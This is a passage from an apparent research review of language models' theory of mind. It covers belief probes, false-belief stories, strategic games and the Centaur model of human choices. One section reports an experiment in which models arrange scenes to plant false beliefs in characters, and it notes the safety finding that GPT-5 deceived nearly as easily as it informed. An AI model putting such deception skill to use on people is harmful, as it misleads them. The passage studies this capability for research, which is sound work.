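A model can behave incorrectly after a change even if a probe can decode the relevant state from its activations. A probe could usually locate the taxi in the model trained on shortest routes, but a few detours were enough to make the model route it through buildings. Similarly, even if a probe can read Sally's belief from a language model's activations, the model may still mispredict what she does when she learns about the ball in an unusual way. That wrong prediction wouldn't show that the model lacks a representation of her belief, as Beckmann and colleagues' results and Mistral's wrong answers about characters like Noor both suggest.

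These methods are harder to apply to people because there is no agreed true state to check. The moves determine an Othello board completely, so researchers can label millions of positions automatically. They can label Sally's belief because they wrote the story to make it obvious. They can't do this for most people in ordinary text, whose behaviour is compatible with many combinations of beliefs, goals and biases. The inductive bias probe has the same limitation, since it can only test for a world model that researchers specify in advance.

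Most of the networks in these experiments also had far fewer parameters than today's language models, and each network learned from only one kind of sequence. The orbit data did not include forces, so training did not directly push the transformer to represent them. People constantly write about beliefs and goals, so a language model should learn about these, at least as people describe them, more easily than the transformer could learn about gravity.

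Vafa and colleagues also tested some general language models in their Manhattan paper, using puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the seating. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were allowed, and its compression score was only 0.21. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but it shows that larger models can also solve a task without reliably tracking its state.

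Human text is also far more varied than taxi routes. The networks trained on random walks and random games did much better after unexpected changes, so variety should help language models too, provided the text includes cases where things go wrong. Novels and court records describe many people who misjudge a situation and have to recover, whereas a company's published procedures mostly describe what happens when everything goes to plan. A language model's knowledge of jealousy may therefore be more reliable in unexpected situations than its knowledge of accounting controls, just as the taxi network trained on random walks was more reliable than the one trained on shortest routes.

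Researchers could adapt the inductive bias probe to beliefs in simple stories. They would label characters only by what they believe, for example by marking every character who thinks the ball is in the box. The model would first be trained further on a few labeled stories in which characters see the ball being moved into the box. It would then label new stories in which characters hear about the move on the phone or infer it from footprints. If the model represents beliefs in a general way, it should mark these characters too, but not those who missed the clue.

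## From attributing beliefs to acting on them

A language model can label a character's belief correctly and still fail to use it when predicting what the character will do or choosing its own actions. False-belief questions about where Sally will look test only for the first failure, and only in very familiar stories.

### Predicting rock and playing at random

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (*Position*, 2024) distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict others' behaviour, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. They argue that most tests of language models measure only the literal kind. Psychologists can rely on such tests because a person who predicts something will normally act on it, but we can't assume a language model will.

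In the simplest experiment, models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win was worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. In response to a separate prompt, the models also predicted the opponent's next move. The measure of functional theory of mind was regret per round, the average gap between what the best player would earn and what the model earned. A player who chooses at random has a regret of about 1.

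| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple counting program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| LLaMA-2 70B (base model) | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |

The base model almost always predicted that its opponent would play rock, but its own moves did not reflect that prediction. The chat version played slightly better, even though its predictions were slightly less accurate, and the smaller LLaMA-2 models showed the same pattern. Riemer and colleagues find this intuitive, since instruction tuning moves a model away from predicting text and towards making decisions.

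These models date from 2023. Predicting rock after fifty rocks also requires no insight into anyone's mind, as the counting program's score shows. The experiment is good evidence for the narrower claim that a model's prediction and its choice can be almost unconnected.

Riemer and colleagues also argue that functional theory of mind doesn't require an explicit model of mental states, because methods that learn good actions directly can express the same behaviour as methods that model the world first. They are right about what the methods can express, but with limited data, a player without an explicit model of mental states may learn a shortcut that fails in new situations.

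### Mary and the mouldy crisps

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can get from a person's beliefs to the behaviour that follows from them. In one of its 1,147 two-sentence stories, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model must say whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", which could signal that the question is about someone's mind. Gu and colleagues call the question about awareness explicit theory of mind and the other two applied, whereas Riemer and colleagues would count predicting behaviour as literal.

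Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | What the character knows | What the character will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

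Scores far below 50% can't come from guessing. The models were answering as though Mary knew what the reader knows. This is the opposite of their mistake with transparent containers, where they treat a character who can see the truth as mistaken. A general bias towards or against false beliefs wouldn't produce both errors. Both errors make more sense if a story's form determines whether a model treats the character as ignorant, since a story about a moved object looks like a false-belief test, unlike a story about shopping.

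The question about reasonableness is the weakest of the three because a model could judge the purchase rather than the person. Paying for mouldy crisps is a bad purchase whatever Mary knew, so such a model would answer incorrectly. The behaviour question is harder to misread. Three annotators had to approve every part of a story before it entered the collection, and Gu and colleagues report that people answered the three kinds of question more consistently than models did.

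GPT-5, from August 2025, is the newest model in the revised version of the paper. Its scores show that the gap persisted in models that reason before they answer, though models released since then may perform differently. GPT-5 also did worse on both applied questions than o1-preview, which is almost a year older, so the gap hadn't been closing steadily.

### Planting a false belief

A stricter test requires a model to cause someone else to hold a belief. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, reversed the Sally story by having the model arrange the scene. The model receives a list of goals, for example that Olivia believes the laptop is in the break room, that Olivia is in the cafeteria and that the laptop is in reception. It can't tell Olivia anything and can only move people and objects, one step at a time. One solution is to bring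 Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and move the laptop to reception while she is away. Some goals concern what one character believes about another's belief, and the larger tasks combine two or three such goals.

Six models attempted 600 tasks each. Forty people recruited online attempted 15 each, using a visual version in which they dragged figures between rooms. For each task, the models also answered questions about a finished story in which the same goals had been met. A model passed only if it answered every question correctly. The percentages below are calculated from the study's published counts and statistics.

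| Player | Goals with only true beliefs | Goals with a false belief | Questions about the false-belief story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86% | 0% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 34% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 77% | 36% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 48% | 81% |
| People | 89% | 55% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 80% | 77% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku's scores show that true-belief goals demand little. A model would usually succeed if it treated "Olivia believes the laptop is in the break room" as an instruction to put Olivia and the laptop there. To give Olivia a false belief, a model has to control what she sees and when, which Haiku never managed to do.

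Slater and colleagues estimate that for Claude Sonnet 4.5 the odds of passing an acting task were about a sixth as high when the goal included a false belief. The raw pass rates, 64% without a false belief and 48% with one, put the odds at about half as high. The two figures differ partly because the estimate leaves out a regression term that shrinks the penalty as the number of goals grows. People also found false beliefs much harder to produce than true ones. Slater and colleagues consider the model's difficulty with false beliefs a good sign for safety, since it suggests that models are better at informing than at deceiving, but they note that the difference between true and false beliefs was much smaller for GPT-5.

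Three of the models fit the pattern in SimpleToM, answering far more questions correctly than they could act on, but GPT-5 didn't. It passed 82% of the acting tasks whose questions it had answered correctly and 73% of those whose questions it had got wrong. Its answers about beliefs were therefore a poor guide to whether it could act on them, and an examiner who relied on the questions would have underestimated it on 74 tasks. Slater and colleagues don't know why GPT-5 differs, but suggest that training models to act as agents may make them better at tasks presented in that form.

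GPT-5 also beat the human participants, who had one attempt at each task and were using an unfamiliar interface. People's success varied less than the models' between settings such as a hospital and a wedding reception, which may mean that people relied on a single general ability while the models relied partly on associations with particular words. The characters in the tasks have no goals of their own, go where the model sends them and believe whatever they last saw. A model can pass by keeping a record of who last saw what and planning with it, so the tasks test whether it can use beliefs in planning, but not whether it can predict what someone will do because of their beliefs.

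### One step deeper than the opponent

Games against an opponent who reacts also require this. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,099 runs of language models with 251 people in two games. One was rock-paper-scissors against programs with a fixed depth of reasoning, which is the number of times a player considers what the other expects.

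| Opponent's depth | What it expects from you | What it plays | What beats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Rock, from habit | Paper |
| 1 | Rock, from habit | Paper | Scissors |
| 2 | Paper, to beat its habit | Scissors | Rock |

The right depth is always one more than the opponent's, and going deeper can lose. Suppose a depth-0 opponent plays rock. If you assume it expects rock from you and will play paper, you play scissors and lose. A good player therefore has to infer the opponent's depth from its moves and adjust.

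GPT-5 earned more than people against all three opponents. For each extra level of depth in the opponent, people's earnings fell by about 0.03 points a round and those of DeepSeek's chat model by 0.23, while GPT-5's rose by 0.06. To estimate what depth each player was using, Sohail and colleagues fitted a formula that assigns a probability to each depth the opponent might have and updates it after every move. By this measure, GPT-5 most often played at the right depth against every opponent, while people clearly did so only against the simplest.

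The comparison favoured GPT-5. Before each move it was given a list of the last ten rounds, which people had to remember, and it had no time limit for reasoning, while people had three seconds. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that giving people the same list would make the test stronger.

### An employee and an inspector

In the other game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk in each of 150 rounds, while a program playing the employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee earns 50 for working when inspected or shirking when not, and nothing otherwise. The employer learns from the employee's choices and tries to anticipate them. Some models also played with an instruction to predict the employer's choice before making their own.

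| Player | Average earnings, ordinary prompt | Average earnings, told to predict first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested |

People averaged about 27, which is not significantly different from GPT-5 or from GPT-4.1 with the instruction. The instruction helped all three models that received it, and Sohail and colleagues attribute this to better reasoning about the opponent. Their other results suggest a different explanation for DeepSeek and Gemini, because only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were significantly worse, yet both earned much more than before. Without the instruction, DeepSeek had shirked in almost 99% of rounds, which is a very poor strategy against an employer who notices. Having to make a prediction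 apparently made it vary its choices, and that was enough to raise its earnings to the level of an employee who flips a coin, which is 25 on average.

In rock-paper-scissors, the same instruction left DeepSeek's overall earnings unchanged but reduced the drop against deeper opponents from 0.23 to 0.12 points per level.

### Do choices reveal beliefs?

Earnings alone can't show whether a player models the employer, so Sohail and colleagues also fitted several formulas to the players' choices in the inspection game. In the simplest, the employee learns only from rewards. The value V of an action moves towards the reward R that it just brought, at a rate η:

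V ← V + η(R − V)

In "fictitious play", the employee instead tracks the probability p that the employer won't inspect, where P is 1 if the employer has just skipped an inspection and 0 otherwise:

p ← p + η(P − p)

"Influence play" adds the employee's effect on the employer. Q is 1 if the employee has just worked and 0 if not, q is how likely the employer thought this was, and κ is the weight of the new term:

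p ← p + η(P − p) + κ(Q − q)

Suppose the employee shirks and gets away with it. The first two formulas make shirking more attractive. The third also includes the effect on the employer, who has just seen someone shirk and is now more likely to inspect, which is a reason to work. Because the formulas predict different choices after the same events, researchers can use a long enough record of play to tell which fits best.

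Influence play fitted people and GPT-5 best. Under the ordinary prompt, reward learning fitted DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 best, and no learning formula fitted Gemini better than a fixed chance of working. When told to predict first, DeepSeek was best fitted by fictitious play, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini by influence play.

A formula can win this comparison without being a good description, because it only has to beat the other candidates. When the researchers simulated the game with the winning formulas, the one for DeepSeek under the ordinary prompt produced the choice to work in 66% of rounds, whereas DeepSeek had worked in 1.4%. The formula for GPT-5 roughly matched its earnings, but the simulated choice changed in 43% of rounds, compared with 53% for GPT-5. In rock-paper-scissors, players who used the right depth more often, according to the fitted formula, did not earn significantly more than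 others of their kind. The finding that GPT-5 used the right depth most often also excludes the 45% of rounds, across players, in which the formula gave no depth a probability above one half.

Even a perfect fit wouldn't establish that a model represents beliefs. The p in the formulas is a running estimate, and a network could choose as if it were computing that estimate while only applying a rule to the last ten rounds. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by intervening on activations, as in the interventions that changed the answer about Carla's cup to Bob's beer. But Sohail and colleagues had no access to the models' activations, and they acknowledge that their method can't reveal the mechanism.

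Changing the rules halfway through would help without any such access. If working then paid only when the employer did not inspect, an employee with an estimate of p could use it to recompute, in the sense used here, and choose well in the next round, while a reward learner would have to lose several times first. The payoffs in both games stayed fixed throughout.

### Writing the steps down

GPT-5 reasoned before each move without being told to, and reasoning models also do better on most altered versions of false-belief stories. Gu and colleagues' attempts to help models with SimpleToM show more precisely what kind of writing helps.

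| Help given | GPT-4o, behaviour | GPT-4o, judgement | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, behaviour | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 15.3% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| Told to consider everyone's mental state | 47.3% | 14.9% | 68.9% | 27.1% |
| Told to think step by step | 62.8% | 39.2% | 77.2% | 39.4% |
| Shown its own answer about what the character knows | 82.8% | 42.2% | 96.9% | 84.1% |

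The last kind of help only reminded the models of their own answer, so it gave them no new facts. Telling them that mental states mattered had almost no effect, so the improvement probably came from having the specific conclusion in the prompt. The models could infer that Mary was unaware of the mould, and could often predict her behaviour from that, but they didn't connect the two unprompted. GPT-4o's judgements were an exception, staying below chance even with the reminder, so retrieving the belief wasn't its only difficulty.

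Reasoning step by step helps less because a model can take the wrong steps. In one story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and her neighbour sees her with it. GPT-4o reasoned that the snake was dangerous, that the neighbour would want to be safe, and that he would keep his distance and call animal control. Its reasoning did not address whether the neighbour knew about the snake. More reasoning of this kind does not help, which may be why raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 increased its behaviour score only from 58.8% to 60.2%.

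Writing a belief down may matter because a network has a limited number of layers. When Llama-3-70B answered questions about what Carla believed, the word for the answer appeared only around layers 52 to 56 of 80. Predicting what Carla would do next depends on that belief, and too few layers may remain to make the prediction. Once the belief is in the text, it is available from the earliest layers, so the model can use the whole network to predict her action. No one has yet tested this explanation on SimpleToM.

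A model that recomputes only in writing still recomputes, just as someone who needs paper for 213 × 261 can still multiply. But it does so unreliably, because it first has to detect that a case calls for thinking about what someone knows, and this is rarely explicit in everyday situations. Later training may teach models to detect such cases. The LLaMA-2 chat models made better use of their predictions than the base models, and GPT-5 used agents' beliefs to choose actions about as well as it answered questions about those beliefs. Neither comparison isolates the effect of any one stage of training, but both are consistent with the idea that models get much of their knowledge about beliefs from next-token prediction and much of their tendency to use it from training to answer, reason and act.

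## Predicting human choices in unfamiliar settings

The most direct test of recomputing is to see whether a language model predicts what real people choose in a situation nobody has written about. The stories and games discussed so far either involved no real people or compared people's success with a model's. Psychologists and economists have now run this direct kind of test with slot machines, gambles and games of strategy, where they can record thousands of choices and know exactly what changed between settings.

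### Ten million choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model called Centaur to predict what people do in psychology experiments. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from Meta, and trained it on Psych-101, a collection of 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. They rewrote each experiment as text transcripts that begin with the participant's instructions, then list what the participant saw in each round, which key they pressed and what they won. The training left Llama's own parameters unchanged, adjusted a small set of new ones equal to 0.15% of the original number, and counted only errors in predicting the key presses. Centaur is therefore still a next-token predictor, but it was trained on far more direct evidence about how people choose than ordinary text provides.

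Binz and colleagues kept a tenth of the participants out of the training data and compared how well Centaur, Llama and established cognitive models predicted those participants' choices. Each cognitive model is a formula for how people behave in one kind of task, such as learning from rewards. Centaur predicted better than the relevant cognitive model in all but one of the experiments they compared.

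Binz and colleagues then tested the model on three settings that were missing from Psych-101. The first changed only the cover story of a common experiment, in which participants choose between two vehicles and look for treasure when they arrive. Each vehicle usually goes to a particular place but sometimes to another. Psych-101 includes versions with spaceships and planets, and the test used magic carpets. The second setting, called Maggie's farm, added a third option to an experiment in which people choose repeatedly between two sources of reward. The third was a set of logic questions, a subject they had deliberately left out of the training data.

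The table shows the average probability that each model gave to the choices people made. These are geometric averages, calculated from the published losses.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Magic carpets | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Maggie's farm | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic questions | 19% | 15% | None available |

The magic-carpet version rules out little beyond the crudest kind of surface regularity, one tied to words such as "spaceship", because the sequence of choices and rewards has the same structure in both versions. The three options in Maggie's farm also fall inside the range of the training data, since Psych-101 has experiments with two options and others with more than three. The cognitive model did hardly better on Maggie's farm than the 33% that an even guess would give, but Binz and colleagues had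 fitted its parameters to the two-option experiment and applied them unchanged.

Centaur's weakest result is on the logic questions, which are the furthest from the training data. The questions were based on the American law-school admission test, which normally offers five answers, so a predictor that treated all five as equally likely would give each one 20%. Centaur did better than Llama, but unless the average also covers other kinds of response, it had learned very little about which answers people choose. Centaur also beat Llama in six further experiments outside Psych-101, including moral dilemmas and economic games, though in one of them the difference was small enough to be chance.

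### Key presses without a task

When Centaur came out, Binz said it "needs to be externally validated by the research community", as Whalen reported in *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior*. Other researchers soon asked whether it responds to the tasks at all. A model that predicts a person's choices from their goals has to use the task instructions, since they determine which choices earn points.

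In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) made three altered versions of the transcripts from the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. One version removed the instructions, another kept only the key presses, and the third replaced the instructions with a false instruction always to choose J.

| Text given to Centaur | Tasks on which it beat the cognitive model |
|---|---|
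| Rounds and key presses, no instructions | 4 of 4 |
| Rounds and key presses, false instructions | 4 of 4 |
| Key presses only | 2 of 4 |

Centaur did significantly worse under all three conditions than with the original text, so it makes some use of the context. Liu and Ding still conclude that it doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

The false instruction is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Liu and Ding argue that a model which followed the instruction would always answer J. But Centaur is meant to predict what the participant does, and the transcript shows the participant repeatedly pressing other keys. A good agent model would therefore also ignore the false instruction, except in the first few rounds. Suppose a reader starts out 99% sure that the participant will obey, and thinks that an obedient participant presses another key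 once in a thousand presses, while a disobedient one does so half the time. One press of another key should lower the reader's confidence in obedience to about 17%, and a second should lower it to almost zero. Removing the instructions also removes less information than it seems to. In one task, where participants decide whether to plant trees, a reader could work out the aim from remarks in the rounds themselves, such as how many points the participant would have earned by planting the tree.

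Centaur's result in the condition with only key presses is harder to explain away, because a string of letters contains nothing about trees or points. Centaur still beat two cognitive models that had full information about the task. It must have used patterns in the presses, such as a person's tendency to repeat the last key or to alternate.

Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, also attribute much of Centaur's advantage over cognitive models to dependencies between successive choices. Centaur still beat those models when Xie and Zhu removed the task and kept the history of choices, but on other tasks it did worse than the models when they removed the history.

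A result in Binz and colleagues' own paper points the same way. For two experiments, one of them a large set of gambles, they estimated a noise ceiling, the best score a predictor should be able to reach given how inconsistent people are. Centaur exceeded this ceiling, which they explain by its ability to pick up patterns across choices that the usual estimate misses. When they had it predict each choice without the earlier ones, it reached about half of the ceiling, which is respectable but no better than the cognitive models.

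Besides offering shortcuts, the history shows what kind of person is choosing. Someone who has avoided risk for twenty rounds will probably avoid it in the next, and an observer who infers caution from this is doing inverse planning. Psychologists usually fit cognitive models to each participant separately, but Binz and colleagues gave each model a single set of parameters for everyone, so it couldn't adapt to individuals. Part of Centaur's lead may therefore come from learning about the individual, which an agent model would also do. The history reflects both a person's habit of alternating between keys and their attitude to risk, so we can't tell from better predictions alone which of them the model used.

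### Centaur without a person to follow

One way to find out is to feed Centaur's own choices back to it, so that it has to complete the whole experiment on its own. In the tests so far, Centaur received the participant's real choice after each prediction, before making the next one.

This is a much harder test. Suppose a player chooses left or right in each of 100 rounds. Left pays better for the first 50 rounds, and right pays better after that. A person might choose left for 55 rounds, notice the change, and choose right for the other 45. The rule "repeat the last choice" correctly predicts 98 of that person's 99 choices after the first, but a player who started with left and followed the rule would choose left in all 100 rounds.

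Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur and Llama on a task in which the better option gave a reward 80% of the time and the worse one 20%, and the two swapped after 50 rounds. Centaur was better than Llama at predicting the choices of a simulated learner that adapts to rewards, but when Centaur played by itself, it responded only weakly to the swap. In some runs it kept choosing the old option until the end, and in others it moved between the two more or less at random. Llama's switching was more like the learner's. This task compared the models with a formula rather than with people, but people do reverse their choices within several rounds of such a change.

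Centaur's training may explain the difference. During training, the earlier choices in a transcript always came from a real person, who would sooner or later respond to the rewards. Under those conditions, Centaur could predict most choices correctly by copying the last one. In free play, no real person's choices interrupt the repetition, and after ten identical choices in a row the transcript looks like that of a person who never switches. A model that derived each choice from the wish to win and the recent payouts would avoid this problem, at least partly.

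Namazova and colleagues also used the horizon task, which is part of Centaur's training data. Participants first make four choices that the experimenter dictates and then either one or six free choices. People try the option they know less about more often when they have six free choices than when they have one, since they will have time to use what they learn. Namazova and colleagues found no such effect in Centaur's free play. In contrast, Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explored about as much as people do on the same task and earned 54.1 points on average, compared with people's 52.8. Namazova and colleagues counted how often the better option was chosen in each round, whereas Binz and colleagues compared average earnings and a fitted measure of exploration. Players can earn similar amounts while exploring at different times, which accounts for the matching earnings, but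 the disagreement about exploration remains unexplained.

The third task was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Centaur had not seen in training. Participants sort cards by an unstated rule, such as matching colours, and have to find a new rule when the old one stops working. A formula designed for the task beat Centaur both at predicting people's choices and at playing like them. Centaur stuck to old rules, and abandoned correct ones, far more often than people do. This result is the most relevant of the three because the task is new to Centaur and success depends on responding to a change.

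A further critique, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, objects that Centaur isn't bound by the basic limits of human cognition, and reports that it behaves in wildly implausible ways after simple changes to experiments or absurd instructions. People's choices depend on what they can notice and remember as well as on what they want. A model without those limits may predict well in ordinary experiments, where the recorded choices already reflect them, but fail when an experimenter pushes people beyond those limits. The critique also argues that successful prediction isn't explanation. That matters a great deal to psychologists, but less here, because this section is about whether predictions remain accurate when circumstances change.

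### Asking for one shekel less

Centaur learns from people's choices. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) instead gave an unmodified language model a theory of how people choose, written in a sentence or two of plain English. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o throughout.

They began with a game that the economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein published in 2012. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. The obvious request is 20. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19 and collect 39, a player who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. Economists call players who ask for 20, 19 and 18 level 0, level 1 and level 2, which correspond to the depths of reasoning in rock-paper-scissors.

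Of the 108 students who originally played, 62% asked for 17 or 18 and only 12% asked for 19. GPT-4o played 1,000 times without further instructions and asked for 19 in 87% of its games. An even spread over all ten numbers would have been much closer to the students' choices than GPT-4o's answers were.

Manning and Horton then wrote ten short descriptions of players, most of them about levels of reasoning, such as "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker". They looked for the mixture of these players that best reproduced the students' requests. The best mixture gave 47% of the weight to players who think one to three steps ahead and 34% to players who vary between zero and five. Most of the rest went to players who pick a low number at random or take the safest amount.

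A good fit to one game proves little, as Manning and Horton show with a second set of players, each instructed to always pick a certain number, such as 17. Mixed in the right proportions, these players reproduced the students' choices perfectly. Manning and Horton then applied both mixtures, unchanged, to two variants that other students had played. In the "costless" variant, every request below 20 pays 17 shekels, so lowering a request further costs nothing. In the "cycle" variant, a player who asks for 20 also gets the bonus if the other player asks for 11. The table gives the distance between each set of players and the students, where 0 is a perfect match.

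| Players | Original game | Costless variant | Cycle variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no instructions | 2.7 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Mixture of reasoning levels | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Mixture of fixed numbers | 0 | Worse than no instructions | Worse than no instructions |

The players with fixed numbers capture only a surface regularity. They fully record what people did but not why, so they can't respond when the payoffs change. The players with levels of reasoning have a goal and a belief about the opponent, and GPT-4o worked out a new request for each variant. Two more sets of players, historical figures and Myers-Briggs personality types, barely improved on GPT-4o even in the original game. Julius Caesar received nearly 90% of the weight among the historical figures.

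The researchers then wrote four games in which 955 new players chose numbers from 1 to 10 or 1 to 7. The mixture of reasoning levels predicted their choices with 53% to 73% less error than GPT-4o without instructions. In two of the games, it predicted the new players' choices better than the original students' choices did, although the structure of the games was almost the same. In both, the new players' choices were more evenly spread than the students', which would favour any forecast that covers many numbers.

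### 883,320 new games

To test the method on a larger scale, Manning and Horton varied six features of the original game, including the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rule for winning it. This gave 883,320 games, almost none of which had probably been described before. They drew 1,500 at random and recruited 4,500 people to play one game each.

In one example, two players each choose a number from 5 to 14. Each receives the chosen number minus two, in points, and both receive 10 more if their numbers differ by exactly 6. The natural starting choice is 14, which is worth 12 points. A player who expects 14 does best with 8, which earns 6 points plus the bonus, or 16. A player who expects 8 should go back to 14, which now earns 22. Thinking further ahead therefore means alternating between 14 and 8, whereas in the shekel game it meant moving down one step at a time. A model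 that had learned only to go slightly below the maximum would choose 13 or 12, numbers that hardly anyone has a reason to pick.

Across the 1,500 games, the mixture of reasoning levels assigned people's choices 3.41 times the probability that GPT-4o without instructions did. Manning and Horton had fitted the mixture to the original students months before the new games existed, and hadn't adjusted it since. They also calculated an equilibrium for nearly every game, which is a way of playing where no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. When a game had several, they used a standard procedure to select one. The mixture assigned people's choices 2.44 times the probability that these equilibria did.

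Both baselines are weak. In 59% of the games, the selected equilibrium has everybody choosing the same number, which real players rarely do. GPT-4o without instructions also puts most of its weight on one number, at least in the original game, and this measure penalizes confident mistakes severely. Some of the 3.41 must therefore come from the mixture's variety alone. The strategic players also reasoned in writing before they chose, which the players without instructions apparently didn't do, although written reasoning seems to have helped the Julius Caesar player little.

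The more interesting result is that the mixture worked at all. Manning and Horton wanted to compare it with a direct calculation of what each level of player would do, but found no mechanical method that works across so many different games. The highest number isn't the obvious first choice when, for example, a large bonus goes to players who both choose the lowest. In each game, GPT-4o had to work out the obvious first choice from the rules and what it had learned about what people find obvious, then reason from there. This is recomputing in the sense used here, in situations that were almost certainly missing from the training text.

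But GPT-4o didn't do this by default. The researchers supplied the theory and took the proportions from a hundred or so human players. Without these, GPT-4o behaved in the original game as if nearly everyone thought exactly one step ahead. However, the prompt asked what number "you" would request, so GPT-4o was playing for itself and may not have been predicting anyone's choice. The pattern still resembles the result with Mary and the mouldy crisps, where models predicted behaviour much better once the prompt contained their own conclusion about what she knew. In both cases, the model could derive behaviour from a belief stated in the text but often failed to supply the right belief unprompted.

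### Five dollars or a gamble

In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) explicitly asked models to predict other people's choices between gambles. They used a set of gambles that at least 15 people had each answered several times. One example is the choice between a certain $5 and a 50% chance of $10. An option's expected value is the sum of each prize multiplied by its probability, so both options are worth $5 and expected value theory favours neither.

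If the chance of winning the $10 rises to 60%, the gamble has an expected value of $6, and someone who maximises expected value will take it. Many people would still prefer the certain $5, because people tend to avoid risk when a gain is fairly likely. This is sensible if the second $5 means less to them than the first. For someone who values money by its square root, $5 is worth 2.24 and the gamble is worth 0.6 × 3.16, or 1.90.

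Liu and colleagues compared five models with people on 9,831 such problems. The table shows how closely the models' predictions correlated with the option with the higher expected value and with people's actual choices, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Predictor | Correlation with higher expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| People themselves | 0.48 | – |
| GPT-4o, immediate answer | 0.28 | 0.48 |
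| GPT-4o, step by step | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, step by step | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Claude 3 Opus, step by step | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3-70B, step by step | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3-8B, step by step | 0.57 | 0.46 |

Reasoning step by step made GPT-4o's predictions more accurate, but it also led the model to predict that people would choose almost perfectly rationally. The larger models predicted more rational choices than the smallest one did. Models made different errors when they answered immediately. In the formula that best described GPT-4-Turbo's immediate answers, people choose rationally in most cases and ignore the probabilities altogether in the rest.

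The wording of the prompt may have contributed. It described each person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which a reader could fairly take as an invitation to calculate. Changing the person's age and sex in the prompt made almost no difference. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict a monkey's choices instead, its step-by-step predictions became less rational and matched people's choices better, with a correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.53 to 0.55 when the prompt described people. So GPT-4o could predict less rational choices, but didn't do so for people unless the prompt called for it.

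### What a bag of sweets reveals

In the second half of the same study, models had to do the reverse and judge how much someone likes an item from what that person chose. Suppose one person picks a bag with a single black sweet over a bag with four sweets of other colours, and another person takes a bag of four colours, including black, because it is the only one available. The first choice is much better evidence of a liking for black sweets. Psychologists had earlier asked people to rank 47 choices of this kind by how strongly they suggest a preference. People's rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with those of an ideal observer who assumes that others choose rationally.

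With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's rankings correlated with people's at 0.97. In another version the items were electric shocks, which made the problem harder, and people agreed less well with the ideal observer. GPT-4o then matched people more closely (a correlation of 0.87) than it matched the ideal observer (at most 0.74). Liu and colleagues conclude that the models' implicit picture of decisions matches how people expect others to act rather than how people actually act.

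The folk-theory view, that training on text yields the theory people hold about one another, predicts this error. But Liu and colleagues didn't test the comparison directly by asking people to predict others' choices in the gambles. They cite a 2006 study in which people expected others to be closer to indifferent about risk than they were. The models err in the same direction, but it is unknown whether they err by the same amount. A correlation of 0.94 with expected value seems higher than any ordinary forecaster would produce.

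The gamble results may also have a simpler explanation. Textbooks and websites present problems with prizes and probabilities as exercises in calculating expected value, so a model that writes out its reasoning may just do the exercise. That would be a surface regularity about a type of text. It fits the large jump between immediate and step-by-step answers, which the folk-theory view doesn't obviously predict. It doesn't fit the results for the sweets, where there is no familiar formula to apply and GPT-4o followed people even when they departed from the ideal observer. Both explanations could be right, the simpler one for the gambles and the folk-theory view for the sweets.

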